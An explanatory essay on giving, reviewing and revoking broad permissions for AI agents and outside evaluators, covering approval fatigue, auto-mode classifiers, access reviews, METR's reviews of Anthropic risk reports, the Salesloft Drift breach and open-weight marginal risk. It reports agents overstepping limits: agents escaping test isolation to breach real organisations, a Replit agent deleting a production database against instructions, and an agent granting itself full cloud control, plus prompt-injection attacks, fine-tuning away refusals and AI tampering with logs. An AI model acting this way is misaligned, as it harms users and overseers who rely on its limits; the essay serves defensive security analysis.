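Restricting an agent's permissions can help if it can't reliably restrain itself, but it can also stop the agent from doing its job. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* notes that a sandbox, an environment that separates an agent from other systems, may block legitimate work. The agent might need a software package from a site that isn't on the approved list, or a file in a folder that nobody expected it to use.

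Developers also have to weigh an agent's flexibility against its security. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 8 of 35 participants said they restricted which tools their agents could reach or how the agents could use them. One participant's agent had become a "predefined workflow", which is easier to secure but can't adapt to situations its designer didn't foresee.

A company can measure how much restricting permissions hinders an agent. *Permission Denied* (2026) presents a framework that runs coding agents with different limits on network access, files and administrator rights, then compares their success and costs with those of unrestricted agents. The operating system enforces the limits, so they hold whatever the agent decides. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that developers also measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on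 users, because counting only blocked attacks would always favour the tightest limits.

### Why people approve almost everything

A company could give an agent broad tools and have a person approve each action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally did this by default. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them.

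Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users seem more willing to object when they can see the whole approach and not just one command, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company could suffer. Even so, permission requests are hard to rely on as a safeguard if users refuse so few dangerous commands.

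According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A user who starts by granting narrow permissions may therefore end up granting very broad ones.

Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. In effect, auto mode grants broad permissions with exceptions. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site.

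Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and announced the change of default in the same post. It didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test cited by *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond the agent's task.

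Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so part of the difference may come from differences in the work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that a business or its customers depend on.

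Anthropic's test of hidden instructions provides less evidence about auto mode, because almost none of the attacks would have succeeded even without the mode's classifier. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with permission checks off and no extra safeguards.

### Predicting what a user would allow

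Software could also learn what each user would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) explains why the methods used on phones don't suit agents. Asking for every permission at installation doesn't work when nobody yet knows what data a task will need. Asking each time the agent needs data defeats the purpose of having one, because a single task may involve many pieces of data.

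In one study, 205 people trained an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share in situations involving health, money and entertainment. Participants often allowed too much or too little. But each person's choices were fairly consistent within similar situations, and often resembled other people's.

Wu and colleagues used these patterns to predict decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 66.9% without any record of a person's earlier choices, and a record of one to four requests raised it by about 11 points. Accuracy reached 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, and it could leave the other decisions to the user.

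If a task required ten decisions and the errors were independent, a system with 85% accuracy would get all ten right only about 20% of the time. It would also repeat users' mistakes, since it learns from people who often allow too much. The study covered sharing data, and people may be more careful about actions such as payments. Prediction therefore seems best suited to data that would do little harm if the system shared it wrongly.

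### Restricting an agent at each step

AgenTRIM, a system proposed by Betser and colleagues, changes an agent's permissions while the agent works. Before anyone uses the agent, AgenTRIM lists the agent's tools, tests what they do and labels each one low-risk or high-risk. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk.

The agent then proposes its next tool calls. If all the calls are low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool. If all are high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed. If they are mixed, AgenTRIM allows only low-risk tools and leaves the high-risk ones for a later step. A separate check compares each high-risk call with a short summary of the task so far. For example, it should reject a payment if the agent is summarising a document.

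Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tasks it completes. Betser and colleagues report that agents using AgenTRIM completed more tasks than unrestricted ones on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions containing attacks. This was true both with and without an attack. Attacks also succeeded less often against AgenTRIM than against the unrestricted agent or AgentDojo's own defences. Several other published defences reduced the number of completed tasks, but Betser and colleagues took those results from other papers and didn't rerun the tests.

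This is good evidence that narrow permissions needn't stop an agent from completing tasks when software can adjust those permissions. However, it comes from the system's designers and a benchmark with a fairly small set of ordinary tasks, and real work may involve tools that are harder to classify. Treating all reading as low-risk is also questionable, because an agent may read private messages it didn't need to see. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) labels the same benchmark's tool for reading received emails as highly sensitive and its tool for sending emails as only moderately sensitive.

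### When isolation fails

Developers often justify broad permissions by saying that the agent works in isolation. The argument is sound only as long as the isolation holds.

In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. An outside investigation found that the agents had also been exchanging messages with one another, so the barriers between them had failed too. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April.

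These agents had unusually aggressive tasks, so their escapes are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would escape. But the incidents undermine the idea that isolation makes any permission safe. The companies let the agents attack because they believed the targets were part of a test, and that freedom became dangerous once the agents could reach real systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also have more security expertise than most companies that use agents.

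Sometimes nothing stops an agent from changing live data while it works. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, although the customer, Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent was doing development work but also had access to the production database. Lemkin's instruction was only text that the model could fail to follow, but a credential limited to a test database would have prevented the deletion. Replit afterwards began separating development databases from production ones automatically.

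Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to assign a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode blocked the assignment, which could have had lasting effects. An agent that can grant permissions needs especially tight limits, because a single mistake could give someone else far more access than the task required.

### Conditions for a broad grant

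Broad permissions are easiest to justify for an agent that works on copies in an isolated environment, such as one that tests changes to a program. Before granting them, the company should test the isolation by using the agent's permissions to try to reach outside systems from within the environment. It should repeat the test whenever someone changes the environment, since a misconfiguration can break the isolation.

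The environment should also contain no live credentials. If the isolation fails, an agent with a token for a test database can't use it on the real one. Suppose the isolation fails in one run in 200, and someone leaves a live credential behind in one run in 50. If these mistakes are independent, both happen in one run in 10,000, or about once a month for a company that starts 10,000 runs a month. One careless setup could easily cause both mistakes, which would make the combination more common. Removing credentials wouldn't stop an agent from exploiting a weakness in someone else's system, as happened at Hugging Face.

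An office assistant can't meet this condition, because it needs the manager's real mailbox to find her invoice. In such cases, a broad grant should cover only actions that the company can reverse. The agent might move messages between folders or edit a spreadsheet that keeps old versions, but it should need separate permission to send mail, make payments or permanently delete anything. Nobody can reverse a disclosure, so the agent is also safer with no way to send what it reads to anyone outside the company.

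Finally, the company needs a protected log, which Povey's optimistic controls also require. The log should record every tool call, including its inputs and results, on a system that the agent's credentials can't alter. Otherwise an agent told to free up disk space could delete the only record of what it had done.

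## How is a broad grant reviewed while it is in force?

An access review checks whether a holder still needs a grant and is using it properly. Under a narrow grant, much of this checking happens whenever the holder makes a request. Nobody approves individual requests under a broad grant, so the review may be the only time anyone reconsiders the grant.

### The steps of a review

A review could work as follows:

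1. The reviewer lists everything the holder can reach. The original approval form is a poor guide, because people also gain permissions through group memberships, shared accounts and old projects, and may have passed some of them on to AI agents.
2. The reviewer compares the list with logs of what the holder used.
3. The reviewer asks whether the purpose still stands, preferably by talking to someone who knows the work.
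4. The reviewer renews, narrows, widens or ends the grant, and records the reason and the date of the next review.
5. If the grant has shrunk, someone tries a removed permission to make sure that it no longer works.

Suppose the researcher investigating the false test reports hasn't opened a training log for two months. She may have finished with the logs, or she may be waiting for an interview, after which she will need them again. Access records can't show which, so the reviewer has to ask her.

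SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers most of these steps. It was written for federal computer systems, but private companies can also adopt it. Control AC-2 requires an organisation to assign managers to its accounts, specify each account's users and privileges, monitor use, and review accounts regularly. The organisation must also tell the managers when a user leaves, changes jobs or no longer needs access. AC-6 limits users, and programs acting for them, to the access that their assigned tasks require, so it applies to AI agents too. A supplement, AC-6(7), adds a periodic check that people still need their privileges.

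NIST lets each organisation decide how often to review accounts, how long an account can go unused before it is disabled, who approves access, and what access a task requires. Someone investigating why a model misreports its tests might need almost any record, so AC-6's least-privilege rule doesn't determine how broad their grant should be.

### Scheduled and triggered reviews

A scheduled review catches slow changes, such as a role that gradually acquired more permissions, but it can miss sudden ones. If a company reviews grants every January and an evaluator's laptop is stolen in February, the next scheduled review is eleven months away.

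Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of AI companies combine periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, reviews triggered by major events, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly. They also want each audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when an important one fails. A grant could work the same way. It might assume, for example, that six named people hold it, that they use company laptops, and that the models they can query are no more capable than those the company had when it signed the grant. If any of this changes, someone has to review the grant.

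At least four events should trigger a review:

- The company trains a more capable model. Permission to query "all internal models" gives the holder much more power than it did a year earlier, although nobody has changed a word of the grant.
- An incident occurs. The review may find that the holder had too much access, or that the investigators need more.
- The holder changes roles. An evaluator who moves to a team that builds tests may no longer need staff messages.
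- Someone breaches the holder's own security. After attackers stole a METR key for public models, for instance, a company that shared private models with METR would have wanted to know where METR kept its other keys.

The company may not learn of a breach at the holder unless the holder reports it. Hurel and colleagues, in their study for RUSI, therefore recommend that contracts require notice of breaches, and that evaluators pass a security assessment before they receive access. The contract should also list what triggers a review. Otherwise, a company could call one whenever an evaluator found something embarrassing.

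### Expiry by default

A grant can continue until someone ends it, or expire on a set date unless someone renews it. If it expires by default, whoever wants it to continue has to justify renewing it.

The main advantage of having grants expire by default is that mistakes become easier to notice. Suppose a company has 100 grants whose purpose has ended, and reviewers overlook ten of them. If grants continue by default, ten people keep access they no longer need, and they have little reason to complain. Those ten grants would end anyway if expiry were the default. Reviewers will also overlook some grants that people still need, but those people will complain when they lose access, and the company can correct the mistake.

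Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, contracts that set an end date, and regular checks for dormant evaluation accounts. They consider lingering access a risk even when an evaluator can only query a model, because she can gradually extract more information. But their table of risks marks lingering access as "not applicable" to someone who can read a model's internals or training data. This seems to be a mistake, since someone whose read access never ended could read every new checkpoint.

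If grants expire every week, managers will renew them without thinking, much as users approve most of Claude Code's permission requests. An expiry date can also fall in the middle of urgent work. A reminder two weeks beforehand and a short grace period would help with this.

A more serious problem is that a company under investigation can end the investigation by letting the evaluator's grant expire, which attracts less attention than revoking it. The term could be long enough for the evaluator to finish and publish, or the grant could renew automatically unless the company gives written reasons that the evaluator may publish. Automatic renewal requires the company to justify ending access, instead of requiring the evaluator to justify keeping it, so it should apply only to the question of purpose. Passwords and keys should still expire on schedule.

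### An agent and an investigator with 200 permissions each

Many companies narrow grants by removing permissions the holder hasn't used. To see when this works, suppose an AI agent that processes invoices and an investigator who looks into misbehaving models each hold 200 permissions, and each has used eight of them in the last 90 days.

The agent completes 50 similar tasks a day. It had used all eight permissions by the end of day 15, and none of the 3,750 tasks since then required another. If future tasks resemble past ones, the chance that the next task needs one of the other 192 permissions is probably below one in 1,250 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Removing those 192 will therefore cause few problems, and it will limit the damage if the agent follows hidden instructions or tries a more powerful tool after an error.

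The reviewer should still ask about rare tasks. An agent that prepares the annual accounts in December may need permissions it never uses between April and June. The company could remove those permissions and let the agent's owner request them again in December.

The investigator completed three investigations in the same 90 days. Three cases are very weak evidence of what the fourth will need. Even if 63% of investigations need a particular permission, there is a 5% chance that three in a row won't use it.

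Suppose each of her 192 unused permissions has a 1% chance of being needed in the next investigation, independently of the others. This roughly fits her record, since 200 permissions at that rate would lead her to use about six in three investigations. The chance that she will need at least one of the 192 is:

1 − 0.99<sup>192</sup> ≈ 85%

A reviewer who judged the permissions one by one and removed all 192 would probably hinder the next investigation, even though each permission was 99% likely to go unused in it. Her grant is meant to cover needs that nobody can foresee, and past needs are a poor guide to those.

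Her unused permissions are still dangerous if someone steals her password. The company could switch off the whole grant between investigations and let her switch it back on by recording a reason, which would automatically notify a reviewer. Three two-week investigations that don't overlap would keep the grant active for 42 of the 90 days. She shouldn't need the company's approval to start an investigation, because the company might not want it to happen.

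### What to measure for an investigator

Since counting used permissions doesn't work for the investigator, a reviewer needs other evidence about whether her grant is useful and whether she is misusing it.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled file openings that she can connect to her investigation | Whether she is looking at things for other reasons | A careful thief can invent a connection |
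| Findings that depend on items nobody listed at the start | Whether breadth helped | An investigation may find nothing because nothing is wrong |
| Requests that the company refused or delayed | Whether the carve-outs are too wide | She can't request items she doesn't know about |
| Time she needs to find a test record in a rarely used system | Whether her access works when she needs it | One system may work while others don't |
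| Amount of material she copies | How much she could take with her | Some analysis requires copies |

The reviewer can check a random sample of the grant holder's file openings rather than all of them. If 5% of the openings had no proper purpose, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. Asking the grant holder to explain 60 openings might take an afternoon.

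The second measure is the most relevant to whether she should have a broad grant. If every finding in two years came from records she could have listed at the start, a targeted grant would probably have served her as well. But the company shouldn't set a target for findings from records she couldn't have listed, because that would give her a reason to exaggerate trivial ones.

### When the grantor is under examination

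These measures depend on an impartial reviewer. A company under investigation has reason to find the investigator's access excessive, and the staff it assigns to the review may work for the managers she has criticised.

Hurel and colleagues divide responsibility for oversight between the developer and the evaluator. The developer alone handles the technical controls, including automatic expiry, and reviews patterns in the evaluator's queries. They share responsibility for reviewing session logs, regularly verifying access and closing accounts at the end. This division makes sense for preventing theft, since the developer runs the systems. But Hurel and colleagues don't say who decides if the two disagree about whether the evaluator still needs access.

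Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A company that suspected an evaluator of misusing access could complain to the nonprofit instead of judging the case itself. As they describe it, though, the nonprofit would have power only over auditors, so it couldn't stop a company from gradually narrowing the access it had granted.

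It may help to split the review in two. The company's security staff can check whether the holder's laptop is up to date and whether she has copied anything unusual. Someone who doesn't report to the managers under examination should decide whether the purpose still stands. At OpenAI, this could be the board committee that hears Transluce's disputes. At Anthropic, it could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in the company. But an independent body is a weak check if it rarely uses its powers. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust can request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. thezvi would at least request one for the next report.

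### What METR discloses about its access

Outsiders can also review a grant if the holder publishes what she received and what she couldn't check. METR has done this in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in increasingly standard terms. The table shows four of these reviews.

| Review published | What METR had | Limits that METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, interviews | It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power |
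| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | It didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published what it shared privately |
| 20 October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| 5 November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

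The most detailed account is in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that training hadn't taught the model to make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. It then wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it published the review. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence.

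Anthropic's answers to the checklist are still confidential, but METR described how one of them changed. Anthropic first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader who knew only that Anthropic had completed the checklist would have had too much confidence in its answers.

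METR also assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be fairly sure that the company hadn't cut anything else.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied the same criteria to five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR accepted all five overall, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

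Besides the redacted text, readers couldn't see the private messages from Anthropic that led METR to drop or soften several criticisms, though METR marked where it did so. In one case, METR had doubted a scan for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of environments, and that staff had checked those in another way. METR then downgraded the problem from significant to minor. Readers can see that private evidence changed METR's mind, but they usually have to trust METR about how good that evidence was.

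Anthropic says it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. It made the text redacted from the Opus 4.6 report available to its technical employees generally, so showing it to a few outside reviewers should add little risk.

METR wrote the two latest reviews under different terms, though they cover different sections of the same August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight and say their engagement began before Anthropic announced its wider access. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. But they had less evidence than METR had used in March, which few readers would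 have known if they had not said so.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came from a "high-access" assessment. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. Despite Anthropic's right to redact, the review also included an unwelcome judgment, that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

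If every evaluator published the same few facts, readers could compare companies and notice when one reduced its evaluators' access. The facts should include what the evaluator requested and didn't receive, because redactions show only what a company removed from a text, not which documents it withheld from the evaluator. Transluce has promised to publish its unmet requests to OpenAI.

### Logging what evaluators do

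Reviewing how someone has used a grant requires a log. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, at Anthropic, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters for dangerous biological content and the logging of suspicious requests on platforms used by about 50,000 outside contractors. The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges in that time, and the company could find misuse only by going back through the raw transcripts.

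Logging also deters misuse if holders know that someone reads the logs, as the hospital trial of email warnings suggests. If a secret leaks, honest evaluators can also use the logs to show that they never opened the file containing it.

A log of an evaluator's searches shows the company what she suspects. If she searches for "run 15" on Monday, managers can agree on an explanation before she interviews them on Thursday. They might also work out which employee told her about it. The log also reveals her test questions. Under EU rules, the Commission can avoid this by requiring a developer to stop logging the Commission's access.

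It is better to record everything a private evaluator does and restrict who can read the log than to keep no log, because without one nobody could detect theft. Software could alert the security team when she copies an unusual amount of data or tries to open an excluded system, without revealing what she searched for. An outside party could hold the key to the full log and release the relevant part if there were good evidence of misuse. After she published, the company could see more of the log, except for her test questions and anything that would identify her sources.

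This arrangement gives up some security, because a patient thief could stay below the limits that trigger an alert. The evaluator also has to trust that the company isn't keeping a second log, since she works on its computers. The company may read all of its own AI agents' searches, so neither problem arises with them, but an agent might tamper with the log. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

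An evaluator's contract could require a record of everyone who opens her log and why, which would make it harder for the company to read the log unnoticed. The contract could also let her publish how often the log was opened, just as METR publishes whether a company used its right to redact.

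## How is a broad grant revoked, and what cannot be taken back?

A review may conclude that a grant should end, or a stolen laptop or leaked password can make it necessary to end it immediately. Broad grants are harder to revoke than narrow ones because the holder may have accounts on dozens of systems and may have passed some of her permissions on to others, so no single action ends all the access.

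### The order of revocation

If someone stole the laptop of the researcher investigating run 15, the company could respond in this order:

1. Disable her identity, meaning the central account that other systems use to recognise her. Nobody can then log in as her.
2. Cancel long-lived tokens. These include API keys and "refresh tokens", which software exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one runs out. Some of them keep working after the company disables the account.
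3. Block short-lived tokens, or wait for them to expire. Many services accept any token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired, without contacting the system that issued it. The company can make these services check a list of blocked tokens, or cut their network connections.
4. Find permissions she passed on. She may have shared a folder, created an account for a test program, or authorised an AI agent that is still running.
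5. Recover the laptop, or erase it remotely.
6. Try her old credentials on each system to confirm that they fail, and watch the logs for anything that still uses them.

If the company blocked short-lived tokens before cancelling the refresh token, the thief's software could get a new short-lived token within seconds. The company should also save her logs before it deletes any accounts, because deleting an account sometimes deletes its history.

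### How long a thief has access

The longest time that someone can misuse a stolen credential is roughly:

time to detect + time to revoke + life of a token that nobody can cancel

If the company takes six hours to notice the misuse and ten minutes to revoke the grant, and access tokens last an hour, the thief has access for up to 7 hours 10 minutes. This maximum applies only if the thief obtained a new token just before the revocation. If the token was already half an hour old, the total is 6 hours 40 minutes.

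Halving the time to revoke would save five minutes, halving the life of the tokens would save 30 minutes, and halving the time to detect would save three hours. The calculation holds only if the company finds every credential. If it misses one refresh token, the thief can keep using it indefinitely.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Salesloft sells a chat agent called Drift that businesses put on their websites. Many of them had connected Drift to Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one service access another with a token instead of a password. Anyone who took these tokens from Drift could therefore access many companies' records without attacking the companies directly.

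Intruders had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025, according to SecurityWeek. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They later took customers' OAuth tokens from the cloud servers that ran Drift. Changing the original account's password might not have removed the guest user, so it is important to check for permissions that a holder has passed on.

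The attackers used the tokens from about 8 to 18 August, according to Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published a timeline showing that the intruders first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August (Cloudflare, 2025). They spent several days finding out what it contained, then copied the text of its customer support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. At that speed, a thief with 7 hours 10 minutes could copy the same data more than 120 times. To prevent the theft, someone would have had to notice the intruders while they were still exploring.

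On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This spared them from having to work out which tokens the intruders had stolen, but it also cut off customers whose tokens nobody had misused. Cloudflare learned of the breach three days later. It then disabled Drift's user account, revoked Drift's credentials, and disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce until it had issued new credentials.

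The revocation on 20 August did not cover all the stolen tokens. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for a separate email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The stolen data also contained passwords and keys that customers had pasted into their support requests, and Larsen and colleagues say the intruders searched for them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data, saw no sign that anyone had misused them, and replaced them all. It couldn't replace its customers' passwords for other companies' services. It notified the affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft.

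Cloudflare now recommends giving outside tools the least access they need. A website chatbot probably didn't need permission to export every support case.

### What remains after revocation

Revoking a grant stops future use of a resource but doesn't retrieve copies, erase what the holder learned or reverse changes she made. Companies rely on contracts, backups and data protection law to deal with these remaining effects.

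| What remains | What can cover it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | A duty to return or delete them and to confirm this in writing | The company can rarely check that no copy survives |
| Knowledge | A confidentiality agreement, or a waiting period before working for a competitor | Breaches are hard to prove |
| Changes to data or software | Logs, backups and a duty to help with repairs | Other people may already have relied on the changed version |
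| Passwords found in the data | Replacing them | Someone has to find them all |
| A model trained on the company's outputs | Terms that forbid such training | Ending access doesn't affect the trained model |

The law imposes some of these duties for personal data. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a contractor that processes personal data for a company must delete or return the data when the work ends, whichever the company chooses, unless the law requires the contractor to keep it.

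If a deletion duty requires an evaluator to destroy her notes on the day her access ends, she can't defend a finding that the company later disputes. Her contract could instead let an outside party keep a sealed copy of the evidence for, say, two years, and open it only if there is a dispute.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives everyone access that it can never revoke. Theft by an insider has the same result. OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain them for harm and that OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access. The larger model takes up about 61 gigabytes, so it is easy to copy and store, and it can run on a single high-end chip. OpenAI also can't withdraw legal permission to use the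 models, because the Apache 2.0 licence it chose is irrevocable.

A developer can still delete its own copy of the files, as LAION did with its image index, but it can't delete anyone else's.

In return, researchers can study the model's internals without asking anyone. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts independent stress-testing among the main benefits of open-weight models. Another team can repeat an experiment on the same weights years later, whereas companies often retire the models they host. A researcher who publishes a result that embarrasses the developer doesn't have to worry about losing access. However, her findings may not apply to a company's most capable closed model.

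### The marginal risk test

Developers often decide whether to publish a model's weights by estimating the "marginal risk". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, defines this as the risk that an open release adds to the risk from existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. The test makes sense for a single decision, because if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits.

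OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it couldn't intervene after release, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Other developers had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, which is a weak measure of risk when attackers can retrain the model. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

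They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of ability. They then trained one version on biology problems, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on the company's other tests. On biology tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model. The retrained model did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger protections. The company concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but wouldn't substantially advance what open models could do.

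Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Their comparison with o3 tends to understate it, because they used a version with no training to refuse, as an estimate of the most an attacker could get from a closed model. Ordinary users had to get past o3's safeguards, and OpenAI could close their accounts. An open model that only matches o3 can therefore still add risk.

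### METR's review of the method

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that might retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and then publish the result.

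METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six. Among other changes, OpenAI added training data in which the model had to find deliberate errors in laboratory protocols and fixed a test that had been overestimating performance.

The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk, but it didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore check much of how OpenAI measured the model, but not the thresholds it used.

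OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but that METR removed one passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. The passage concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria.

### Objections to marginal risk

If each release raises the existing risk by 5%, 15 releases will more than double it, even though each one looks acceptable on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says companies or regulators first need a stable limit on the total risk they will tolerate.

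The marginal risk of a release therefore depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Under the second baseline, every careless release makes the next one look safer. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies have written a version of the second baseline into policies that let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

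The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects that the concept of marginal risk excuses unacceptable risks. It argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be no less than about a tenth of the total. A commenter disagrees with a counterexample. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance would be 99.2%. Without one of them it would still be 96%, so each developer's marginal contribution would be only 3.2 percentage points. This answers the post's arithmetic but strengthens its broader objection, because all three developers could truthfully claim to add little to a nearly certain disaster.

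Transformer criticises OpenAI for basing its gpt-oss decision on a changing standard and internal frameworks, without external oversight. METR's review provided some outside scrutiny, but not of the decision itself. Transformer adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

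The comparison still has some use despite these objections, but a developer should use it together with a fixed limit on total risk. If a model stays below the limit, its marginal risk can help the developer decide whether publishing it is worthwhile. If it exceeds the limit, the existence of a similar model shouldn't be enough to justify publishing it.

Governments could set such a limit, but the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Open models seem to need the review more, since a developer can still restrict a closed model if the reviewers miss something.

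### The gap between open and closed models

Marginal risk also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. If open models are a year behind, a developer can watch how people misuse a hosted model before anyone publishes an open equivalent. A smaller gap gives developers less warning.

The gap between open and closed models has shrunk, according to recent work, but its size is less clear. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open models as rapidly closing the gap. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says it has narrowed considerably, and cites a result where gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on questions about biological risks. But that result dates from August 2025, covers one subject, and doesn't show how many months open models are behind.

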